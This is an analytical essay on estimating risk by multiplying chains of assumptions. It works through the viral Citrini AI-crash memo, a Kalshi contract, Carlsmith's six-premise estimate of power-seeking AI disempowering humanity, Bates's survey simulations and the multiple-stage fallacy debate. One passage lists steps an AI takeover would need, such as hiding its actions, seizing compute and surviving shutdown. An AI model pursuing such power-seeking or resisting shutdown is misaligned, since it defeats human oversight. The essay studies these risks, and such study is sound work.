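In the last third of the memo, Citrini and Shah turn to debt. Investment funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that subscription income would continue, and insurers turn out to hold much of the risk. Mortgages that were sound when banks made them become doubtful because the borrowers' careers have collapsed. The government needs to support more households just as its wage tax revenue shrinks. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. Citrini and Shah then return to February 2026 and remind readers that none of this has happened and there is still time to prepare.

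Citrini and Shah use most of the devices that raised estimates in the experiments. Every event has a cause in the paragraph before it. The companies are real, some with their stock symbols, and invented Bloomberg headlines report their results to a tenth of a percentage point. The drop in the product manager's income from $180,000 to $45,000 makes the story less probable, but it is probably the part people remember.

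Citrini's memo ran to about 7,000 words, and the social media post that launched it got 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). News coverage didn't always present the memo as a scenario. In *Fortune*, Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) calls it "financial fiction" in the first sentence, but three paragraphs later describes Citrini as "forecasting" that software companies will default on billions in debt.

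### Whether the memo moved the market

On Monday, February 23, the first trading day after the memo was published, the S&P 500 fell 1% to 6,837.75 and the Dow Jones fell 1.7%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). Two days later, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote more cautiously that the memo "may have played a role". He was reminded of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened some listeners who took it for news.

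There is some evidence that it did. Sosnick (2026) reported in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a note Interactive Brokers published during Monday's trading, that people were calling the memo the immediate cause. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk* reported that CNBC also heard it cited on trading floors. The columnist Josh Barro thought the memo made little sense, but in *Good Things Are Good* he called it "surprisingly influential" and pointed to the shares of companies it names.

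But investors had other news to react to that day. President Trump had just raised his new global tariff to 15%, after the Supreme Court struck down the old ones. IBM's shares fell 13% after Anthropic described new programming abilities in Claude Code, and an Anthropic tool for finding security flaws had been pushing down cybersecurity stocks. CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* attributes Monday's fall to AI fears and tariffs without mentioning Citrini. The AI fears also predated the memo. Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on February 12, ten days before the memo came out, as investors sold companies that AI might hurt. That drop was bigger than Monday's.

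The memo probably made that day's fall in prices somewhat worse, but nobody can say by how much. Traders' explanations on the day are weak evidence, because a viral story is easy to name when someone asks why prices are falling. A better test would compare the companies in the memo with similar companies that weren't in it, and account for the day's other news.

Even if the memo had caused the whole fall, that wouldn't show that investors took it for a prediction. Suppose they had previously thought a 38% crash impossible, and the memo persuaded them that it had a 2.6% chance. If nothing else changed, the value they put on the index should drop by 0.026 × 38%, or about 1%. A fall of that size is therefore consistent with investors having believed the memo's label.

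### Critics and defenders

The trading firm Citadel Securities published the best-known rebuttal of Citrini's scenario, *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), on February 24. It mocks the idea that anyone could infer the path of job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. Citrini had claimed no certainty, so this criticism doesn't apply, but the rebuttal's economic arguments are better.

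Flight begins by citing an 11% year-on-year rise in job advertisements for software engineers and a survey that showed little change in how many people used AI at work every day. These figures are evidence against the memo's opening, in which layoffs are already under way in early 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2027.

He then argues that the loop has limits. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than AI uses now. That demand would raise the price of computing, and companies will keep workers wherever computing costs more than they do. New technologies also tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining users gain less from them, and an AI that helps to improve itself doesn't speed up companies' purchasing decisions.

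His last main argument is that "Ghost GDP", in which output grows while demand collapses, breaks an accounting identity. National output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, so if measured output is rising, at least one of these must be rising too. That seems right, but Citrini could say instead that output rises until consumers run out of money and then falls. This version is consistent with the identity and loses little of the original story.

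Krugman's objection is more fundamental. If AI makes some things cheaper, buyers spend the savings elsewhere, so disrupting part of the economy gives no reason for total demand to fall. The only exception he can think of is that the losers might have so much debt that they must cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs, and he sees no evidence for this. The last third of the memo, on software loans and mortgages, is an attempt to describe that exception. The two sides therefore disagree less about theory than they seem to, and mostly about how much the people and companies most exposed to AI owe.

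Flight also lists the conditions needed for AI to cause a lasting fall in demand: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment to absorb the profits, and unlimited growth in computing. This is useful because it makes the scenario's assumptions explicit. But the list is stricter than the scenario requires. Unemployment of 10.2% is a very bad recession, but it is far from near-total replacement of labour. Adding conditions that a scenario doesn't need makes it look less likely than it is.

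Several critics thought speed was the scenario's weakest condition. Axios questioned whether companies could cut staff so fast, and whether Washington would stand by while they did. In the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the economist Anil Kashyap said the scenario has large organisations responding "way, way more quickly than is plausible". The same article reports a poll of finance experts on whether, if AI brings a productivity boom in services within five years, it will substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many office workers. Even with the boom assumed, 61% were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed, weighted by confidence.

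Ernie Tedeschi, the chief economist at the payments company Stripe, said in a post quoted by Axios that the most likely answer to whether AI will be radically different from all earlier shocks is "No, not fundamentally". Citrini could agree with him, since a memo about a tail risk requires only a small chance that the answer is yes.

Some readers defended the memo on those grounds. The business writer Charlene Li thought it squeezed perhaps 10 to 20 years of change into a few, but still recommended it in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader* as a stress test that managers could use to find out what would break. That use doesn't depend on the date, though a change spread over 20 years would give workers and lenders time to adjust and might never produce the crash.

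The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, whom Lichtenberg cites, defended part of the memo's economics by pointing to the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. The precedent supports the memo's claim that workers can miss out on the gains from new machines. It offers little support for the claim that the economy then collapses, since the British economy kept growing.

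The investor Michael Bloch replied with his own story, *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM*, which copies the format and promises "Same premise, same rigor, opposite conclusion." Readers can repeat Tetlock's test by reading the two together. A reader who finds the crisis 40% likely after the first memo and the boom 70% likely after the second has assigned a total probability of 110% to two futures that can't both happen, leaving none for less dramatic outcomes.

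### A contract on the Citrini scenario

Shortly after the memo appeared, the prediction market Kalshi opened a contract called "Will the Citrini scenario happen?" A contract needs events that official statistics can settle, so Kalshi had to replace the story with a class of futures. The contract pays out if at least three of these five things happen in data released after its launch and before July 2028:

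- the monthly unemployment rate exceeds 10%
- the S&P 500 falls more than 30% below its close on the day the contract was issued
- home values fall more than 10% in a year in New York, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Chicago, Houston or Phoenix
- the labour share of gross domestic income (GDI, the total of all incomes earned in the country) is below 50% in the first figure released for any quarter
- consumer prices are lower than a year earlier in any month.

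In March 2026, Kalshi reported that traders' estimate of the chance had risen from about 10% to above 30%, after more than $14 million of trading. In June, the contract was listed at 31% on *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that carries the contract.

A reader can check whether such a price is reasonable without any theory of AI. Imagine a hundred equally likely futures. If the contract pays out in 30 of them, each of those 30 contains at least three of the five events, which makes at least 90 events in all. The five separate probabilities must then add up to at least 90%. In general:

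P(at least 3 of 5) ≤ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 3

At a price of 30%, the five conditions must have an average chance of at least 18%. That minimum is enough only if either exactly three of the events happen or none do. If the events were independent, an 18% chance for each would give the contract only about a 4% chance of paying out, and each would need about a 39% chance to justify the price. The actual requirement is between 18% and 39%, because a deep recession tends to cause several of the events together.

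The labour share has been falling for a long time. In October 2026, International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* reported that the workers' share was at its lowest in nearly 80 years, apparently on a different official measure from the one in the contract. A low on that measure doesn't mean the contract's measure is below 50%, so the report doesn't show whether the condition has been met.

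If a first release puts the labour share below 50%, the contract needs only two of the other four events, so its probability is at most half the sum of their probabilities. A price of 30% would then require those probabilities to add up to at least 60%. A reader who counts the labour share as settled might give 5% to unemployment above 10%, 15% to the fall in shares, 10% to the fall in home values and 6% to falling consumer prices. Her total is 36%, so she can't consistently give the contract more than an 18% chance.

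The other conditions with recent figures look far from being met. The St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.2% in June 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) puts the S&P 500 at 7,385 in early November. If Kalshi issued the contract with the index near its February 23 close, the index would have to fall about 35% from that November level to meet the condition. AI stocks did fall later in November. EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) reports that on October 13 traders gave the index a 72% chance of passing 8,000 in 2026, and on November 20 they gave it 6%.

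The contract can pay out even if AI did not cause the downturn. A contract with the same rules running from late 2007 to early 2010 would have paid out. Share prices fell by more than half, home values in Phoenix and other cities dropped by far more than 10% in a year, and for several months of 2009 consumer prices were lower than a year before. Unemployment peaked at exactly 10.0%, but three conditions were enough. The rise in the contract's price in early 2026 is also ambiguous, because war broke out in the Middle East at about that time and traders may have been pricing in an ordinary recession. Even the labour share, the condition closest to Citrini's story, is poor evidence of AI's effects, since economists dispute how much of its long decline comes from automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how businesses record their income.

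The scenario the contract is named after could also happen without meeting the contract's conditions. In the memo, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% by June 2028 from a peak near 8,000, which leaves it at about 4,960. That is only 27% below its level on February 23, so the share price condition would narrowly fail.

Kalshi wrote that its market "suggests the threat is more plausible than some may think". At best, though, the price gives an upper limit on the chance of an AI-driven crisis severe enough to meet the rules. To estimate that chance, a reader has to decide how often AI would be the main cause when the contract pays out. If she thinks it would be half the time, a 30% price implies a 15% chance of the kind of crisis that Citrini described.

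## How to multiply a chain of assumptions

Halving Kalshi's price to estimate the chance of an AI-driven crisis means multiplying two steps: the contract pays out, and AI is the main cause. Most AI scenarios need more steps than that. The chain rule gives the probability that all of them happen. For three claims it is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

In a short version of Citrini's story, AI leads companies to lay off a large share of their office workers by 2028 (A), total spending falls (B), and homeowners default on their mortgages in large numbers (C). P(A) is an ordinary forecast. To estimate P(B|A), the reader has to imagine that the layoffs have already happened and ask how likely spending would be to fall. For P(C|A and B), she has to imagine both the layoffs and the fall in spending, rather than ask how likely mass defaults are today, when most borrowers still have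 their jobs. If her three answers are 20%, 30% and 40%, multiplying them gives the whole story a 2.4% chance.

The claims can go in any order, but following the order of events is usually easiest. In a longer chain, each new factor is the probability of a claim given that all the earlier claims are true.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses a chain of assumptions to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world that is fairly accurate about the effects of gaining power over people.

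The table keeps Carlsmith's wording where it is short. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises hold | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 65% | 65% |
| 2. "There will be strong incentives to build APS systems" | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It will be "much harder" to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but are "at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway" | 40% | 20.8% |
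| 4. Some deployed APS systems will "seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways", doing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking will grow "to the point of permanently disempowering" nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. "This will constitute an existential catastrophe" | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. Premise 4 shows why the conditions matter. He gives a 65% chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) by seeking power, supposing that companies can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find dangerous ones much easier to make than safe ones. He writes that the probability "goes up a lot" under these conditions, and 65% would be an extraordinary forecast without them. He keeps it below 100% mainly because smaller accidents might warn people in time, the systems might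 be too limited to do so much harm, and companies would have strong reasons to avoid such an expensive mistake.

He asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Modest changes to the premises can greatly change the product of a long chain if they all go the same way. Six premises multiply to about 1% if each is given 46%, and to about 40% if each is given 86%.

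### How Carlsmith's estimate changed

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to the report putting his estimate above 10%. He gave no reasons and no new probabilities for the premises. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, the total would have risen only to 9.9% with the other probabilities unchanged. He must have raised the probability of at least one later premise, or allowed more for catastrophes that don't fit the chain.

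The closest thing to an explanation is an essay Carlsmith wrote about a year later, after the release of GPT-4. He says AI risk had long seemed abstract to him, even though he found the argument strong, and that he used to treat his gut doubts as a sign that the argument might be missing something. Then he tried the new language models and was surprised, at a gut level, by progress he had already expected on paper. He concluded that his gut feelings had not reflected information he already had, and he now gives his gut doubts less weight. This is a reason to discount one source of doubt, but it doesn't show which of the six premises should get a higher probability.

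The essay also explains why someone with a small estimate may reasonably expect it to rise. On Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, if premise 1 came true and nothing else changed, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. He therefore had a 65% chance of becoming more worried and a 35% chance of seeing this risk disappear, at least until 2070. Weighted by probability, the two outcomes still average 5.1%. A reader in late 2026 who considers the first two premises settled, and otherwise agrees with the 2021 report, should be at 9.9%, even if her view of how dangerous AI is hasn't changed.

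In November 2025, Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was joining the AI company. He describes himself as "substantially more worried" about misalignment than he thinks people there typically are, and gives a double-digit chance that frontier AI will destroy or disempower humanity. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and isn't calculated from a set of premises, so it can't be compared directly with the 5%.

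### Where chains go wrong

| Mistake | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| Using a step's stand-alone probability | Too low if the earlier steps make it likelier, too high if they make it less likely |
| Treating linked steps as independent | Too low if the steps tend to happen together, too high if they tend to exclude each other |
| Requiring a step that is optional | Too low |
| Leaving out other routes to the outcome | Too low |
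| Leaving out a step that is needed | Too high |

Suppose we ask someone who shares Carlsmith's views how likely AI is to permanently disempower humanity by 2070, without first taking her through the earlier premises. She would say about 5.4%, the running product after premise 5. If she then entered 5.4% for premise 5 instead of 40%, the final estimate would fall from 5.1% to 0.7%, because she would have counted the first four premises twice.

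The same mistake gives too high an answer when one step makes another less likely. Suppose AI companies have a 50% chance of racing at full speed and a 50% chance of spending a year on safety tests, but only a 10% chance of doing the tests if they race. Multiplying the stand-alone figures gives a 25% chance of both, but the correct answer is 5%.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) finds a link of this kind in a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, AI destroys humanity only if four protections fail: technical barriers to very powerful AI, a ban on developing it, alignment, and oversight that catches and disables dangerous systems. If each protection has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the risk is 6.25%. But some methods of oversight may depend on aligned AI. If half of them do, a failure of alignment cuts oversight's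 chance of working from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises to 9.4%. Grossi gets 10.4% by also counting oversight methods that depend on a ban.

His correction is needed only if the 50% for oversight was a stand-alone figure. Cappelen and colleagues define it as the chance once the earlier protections have failed. A reader who pictured a world of misaligned AI before choosing 50% has nothing to correct, though a reader could easily forget this step.

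### Two worldviews

A reader can ask how likely each step is, given the earlier ones, and still treat the steps as independent. This happens when she supposes that the earlier steps have happened but doesn't consider what kind of world they would be likely to happen in.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two worldviews. In one, AI is hard to control and people handle it badly, so each of five steps towards a catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, both are less of a problem, and each step has a 30% chance. Within each worldview, the steps are independent. Her average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or 7.8%.

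That is far too low. The chance of all five steps is 0.9⁵, or 59.0%, under the pessimistic worldview and 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, under the optimistic one. She thinks the two worldviews are equally likely, so her overall probability is the average, 29.6%.

The chain rule gives the same answer if she updates her view of the world as she goes:

| Step | Weight on the pessimistic worldview before the step | Chance of the step | Running total |
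|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 29.6% |

Step 1 is three times as likely under the pessimistic worldview as under the optimistic one, so supposing that it has happened raises the probability of the pessimistic worldview from 50% to 75%. The chance of step 2 is then 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. By step 5 she is supposing that the first four steps have happened, so she should be almost sure that the pessimistic worldview is right.

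Few people can do this in their heads. Carlsmith lists the difficulty as a possible bias in his own method, and some critics think it is so serious that multiplying stages is a fallacy. An easier approach is to work through the whole chain separately for each worldview and average only the final results.

### Optional steps and missing steps

Carlsmith's premise 2 requires strong incentives to build APS systems, but a catastrophe could happen without them. As he notes, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity. His appendix has a shorter chain without this premise, which we can use to estimate how much probability the requirement excludes. There he gives premise 3 a 35% chance, down from 40%, because it is no longer conditional on strong incentives. For the two figures to be consistent, premise 3 must have a 15% chance when incentives are weak (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%).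 If the later premises kept their probabilities, catastrophes without strong incentives would add only about half a percentage point to the total.

The shorter chain is also a check on the longer one. Its three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, multiply to 4.6%. Because it requires less, its probability should be at least as high as that of the six-premise chain, yet it is half a percentage point lower. The estimates are too rough for this gap to matter, but a large gap in the same direction would mean that some of them were wrong.

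Routes that a chain leaves out can add a lot to the total probability. Carlsmith treats 5% as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add perhaps one or two percentage points for those that don't fit his premises. His report doesn't cover catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, so a reader who wants the chance of any AI catastrophe has to estimate those separately. If they also had a 5% chance and were independent of catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, the chance of at least one would be 9.8%.

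Leaving out steps can have the opposite effect, making the estimated risk too high. In the model Grossi discusses, humanity survives if any one protection works, so each protection that nobody has thought of is another step that has to fail. Grossi shows that adding one unlisted protection with a 50% chance of working lowers the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. With four such protections, the risk falls to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number, or even a range, on what the list leaves out.

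That goes too far. The answer drops to 0.39% because he gives each of the four protections the 50% chance he had first given to all unlisted protections together. If a reader's 50% is the chance that something unlisted saves humanity, she should give four equally good protections about a 16% chance each, and her answer stays at 3.1%. Her 50% may still be a poor guess, but it doesn't depend on how many protections she divides it among.

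A short chain can still account for every step. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 5 has to cover everything between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. AI systems might need to hide what they are doing, break into well-defended computers, get money and computing power, and survive attempts to shut them down. If the 40% already allows for all this, listing the steps separately wouldn't change the total. But a reader may picture one successful takeover and forget how many things had to go right for the AIs. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can hide this.

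### When the inputs are uncertain

Carlsmith gives a single number for each premise, though he is unsure of all of them. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends tools other than best-guess probabilities because there is so little evidence about AI catastrophes. A smaller change is to replace each number with a range of values and say how likely each value is.

Let p be the chance of one step, and q the chance of the next step if that one happens. A reader who is unsure of both should take the average of p × q over all the possibilities she considers, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. Writing E for such an average:

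E[pq] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q)

Cov(p, q), the covariance, is positive if q tends to be high when p is high, and negative if q tends to be low when p is high. In the two-worldview example, the averages for the first two steps multiply to 36%, and the covariance adds 9 percentage points, giving the 45% in the table. If one worldview had instead put the first step at 90% and the second at 30%, and the other worldview had done the reverse, the covariance would have been minus 9 points and the answer 27%.

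When the covariance is zero, multiplying the averages gives the exact answer, however unsure the reader is about each input. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore doesn't make an outcome more or less likely unless the inputs are linked. But when the inputs are uncertain, different ways of choosing a "middle" value can give very different answers.

Suppose a reader gives each of three unrelated steps a 90% chance of happening, but thinks there is a 30% chance that she has misjudged any given step and its true chance is 10%.

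| Steps she has misjudged | How likely that is | Chance that all three steps happen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 72.9% |
| One | 44.1% | 8.1% |
| Two | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Three | 2.7% | 0.1% |

Her best guess for each step is 90%, and the product of her best guesses is 72.9%. The median of the final column, weighted by likelihood, is 8.1%. The mean is 28.7%, which she also gets by multiplying her averages for the three steps, each 66%. To bet on whether all three steps will happen, she should use the mean, because it weights every possibility by its likelihood. The product of her best guesses leaves out the chance that those guesses are wrong. She can use the median to see that the risk is more likely than not to be below 10%.

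### "Dissolving" AI risk

Alex Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) applied this kind of analysis to Carlsmith's model. Bates, a health economist who also published the essay under the pen name Froolow, entered it in a contest where a philanthropic fund offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. He surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten and two forums where people discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. He dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that someone would build artificial general intelligence, and added a question to separate out-of-control AI from AI that people deliberately use to kill. Multiplying the typical answer to each question gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

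Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he picked a respondent's answer to each question at random, usually from a different person each time, and multiplied the answers. He borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. They argued that the average estimate of how many civilisations exist can be huge even if there is a good chance that none do.

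Slightly more than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. Low results are common because one very low answer makes the whole product low, and no high answer can raise it again, since even 100% leaves the product unchanged. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each simulated risk to odds, multiplied all the odds together, took the 5,000th root (by an approximation) and converted the result back to a probability. This kind of average gives a lot of weight to very small numbers. For two equally likely risks of 1% and 49%, the ordinary mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is about 9%.

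Several commenters correctly objected that 1.6% can't be the probability of catastrophe. One pointed out that in 7.6% of the simulations the risk was above 35%. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. The ordinary mean of all the simulations was about 9.6%. A geometric mean of odds can work well for combining several people's forecasts of one event, but here it was used to average over different ways the world might be. Bates replied that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that he cared more about the whole distribution than about any single figure.

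Replying to another commenter, he multiplied the ordinary average answers for each question and got 9.7%, almost the same as the simulations' mean. The covariance formula predicts this because the simulations picked each answer separately, which makes the covariance zero. The simulations therefore did not lower the mean.

Picking the answers separately also caused a problem. Someone pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the others, and mixing answers from different people breaks that link, just as multiplying the averages did for the two worldviews. Bates had named this weakness in the essay. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and even the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. He thought the difference was too small to overturn his conclusions, given how uncertain the inputs were. That may be fair for the shape of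 the distribution, but the overall probability nearly doubles.

Whether to keep each respondent's answers together depends on why the answers are linked. If some respondents are just gloomy, the link reflects their temperament, and there is a case for removing it. If respondents have coherent views about how AI works, each set of answers describes a possible world and should stay together.

The headline figure also depends on a few extreme answers. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the figure from 1.6% to about 7%.

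The distribution is still useful for deciding what to study. Of the questions about out-of-control AI, whether AI that had started seeking power could go on to disempower everyone best separated the safe simulated worlds from the dangerous ones. The 14 self-described experts thought this about 75% likely, while the other respondents thought it about 50% likely. Bates recommended more research on that question and advised funders to prepare separate plans for a low-risk and a high-risk world instead of one plan for a middling risk.

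That advice works best if the level of risk is a fixed fact that research can uncover. But several of Carlsmith's premises depend on what companies and governments choose to do, and a respondent may have given a low answer because she expected them to take precautions. If funders conclude from her answer that the world is safe and stop paying for those precautions, her answer will become too low.

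## The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

In March 2016, Yudkowsky described a mistake he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that have to happen before an event, gives each a probability, and multiplies them until the event looks very unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks the resulting number is usually too small. He had earlier called the mistake the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people make it while trying to avoid the error that Tversky and Kahneman's students made about Linda.

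Yudkowsky gives three reasons why the final probability comes out too low. The main one is that people don't update enough on the earlier stages. Even when they remember to suppose that those stages have happened, they tend to picture the world they already expect, with one fact changed. He suspects that we would change our minds much more if we watched the earlier stages happen than we do when we suppose they have.

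People also forget that other routes may lead to the outcome, which make some of the listed stages optional, and they tend to give every stage a middling probability. If an event is 90% likely and somebody splits it into ten stages, the stages have to average about 99% each. A reader who distrusts any figure above 90% will give every stage 90% and get 35%. Yudkowsky thinks this is a particular danger for people who have read a lot about overconfidence. A sceptic who wants a lower answer can always add more stages.

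### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's example came from Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which listed the stages Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave him a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's 2%.

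By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky reckoned that this meant roughly a 90% chance of accumulating the delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. He says those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market's support. Trump won the nomination that July.

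Trump's win is only modest evidence against the 2% forecast, since it was only 6.5 times as likely under a 13% forecast. Yudkowsky also chose the example after the forecast had started to look bad. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver's team had compared Trump to Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, two Republicans whose campaigns collapsed four years earlier. Multiplying six 50% chances would have given either of them a low probability too, but because they lost, nobody would now cite that forecast as an example of a fallacy.

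The market price of 74% is better evidence, although it is also only a forecast. If the stages had been separate coin flips, passing the first four would not have changed the odds of passing the last two. Traders evidently thought that a candidate who could win the early contests was likely to win the later ones.

The case doesn't show that dividing the campaign into stages caused the error. In a review of his own mistakes, quoted in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016), Silver blamed the lack of a statistical model. The polling analyst Sam Wang largely agreed in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), writing that the data had long pointed towards Trump and that Silver had gone beyond it. If Wang is right, six stages with probabilities based on polls might have worked well enough.

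Silver later thought that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate", in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a MetaFilter discussion. Raising each of the six stages from 50% to about 71% would have given 12.5%, which is within that range.

Assigning 50% to each stage isn't neutral, though it can look modest when a forecaster knows little. Seventeen well-known Republicans ran for the 2016 presidential nomination. If Silver had given each of them a 50% chance at each of the same six stages, their chances of winning the nomination would have added up to 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win it.

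### Defences of multiplying

In his post, Yudkowsky also attacked a page by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, calling it an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that future doctors could revive someone whose body was frozen after death. He had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and given each a probability.

In a reply below the post, Kaufman said that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier things not going wrong, though he hadn't made this clear. He had left out other routes on purpose because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. He also objected to the suggestion that he wanted a low answer. He said that two friends had mostly convinced him cryonics was promising, that he would have loved it to work, and that he became sceptical only when he tried to put numbers on his remaining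 doubts. He asked for more examples of people using this approach, and evidence on whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. On Kaufman's figures, there was only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make it more likely that somebody develops revival technology. Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust each later probability to fit them, which is very hard to do thirty times.

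Kaufman's request for more examples still seems reasonable. A proper test would collect many staged forecasts made in advance and compare them with how often the events happened. Yudkowsky instead offers a few striking failures, which don't show that the method is biased on average.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can't be a fallacy in itself, because the chain rule of probability is a theorem. Yudkowsky's three reasons for calling it a fallacy describe ways of misusing the rule, some more serious than others.

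Overlooking other routes to an outcome often matters less than people suppose, because many outcomes are very unlikely without most of the listed stages. A candidate can't win a nomination without delegates, for example. A careful forecaster can learn to stop defaulting to middling probabilities. Updating far enough on the earlier stages is harder, partly because people usually break a claim into stages when someone else believes it and they don't. Each stage that comes true is then evidence that the other person understands something they have missed.

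Suppose a reader gives each of four events a 50% chance, while her brother gives each 90%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that his estimates are right. If the first three events happen, she should raise that 20% to 59% and give the fourth event a 74% chance, even if she still can't follow his reasoning. Few people would change their estimates this much if they only imagined the first three events happening.

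### Soares's objection to Carlsmith

Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* applies this criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to look uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for the six premises of Carlsmith's main argument and 12.5% for the three in his appendix. Soares points out that 5% lies between these figures, close to their geometric mean, and worries that the estimate comes mostly from the number of steps.

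Carlsmith's two chains are evidence against the claim that the number of steps largely determines the answer. If it did, halving the number of steps should have raised the result a lot, but the result fell slightly, from 5.1% to 4.6%. The evidence is weak because Carlsmith already had the first answer in mind when he wrote the second argument and may have adjusted his probabilities to match.

Soares gives the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then quickly estimated all six and got 69%, and he takes the eight-point drop as a sign that he hadn't updated far enough either. He thinks the probabilities of later stages should become so extreme that splitting a claim further can't lower the total. He argues that if the first one or two stages someone named in advance come true, whatever led that person to name them was probably right about the rest too.

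Soares also objects to how Carlsmith checked for bias. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of things going well, but survival still needed only one of six things to go right, while catastrophe needed all six to go wrong. If each had a 50% chance of going right, the probability of survival would be 63 in 64. Soares suggests an argument in which survival also requires several conditions to hold together. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take it seriously. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% makes survival only 22.5% likely.

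Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed out that people might survive without all three. For example, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. Soares's chain for survival therefore treats optional stages as necessary, which is one of the mistakes Yudkowsky described. Soares offered the chain only as an illustration, and the numbers weren't his own.

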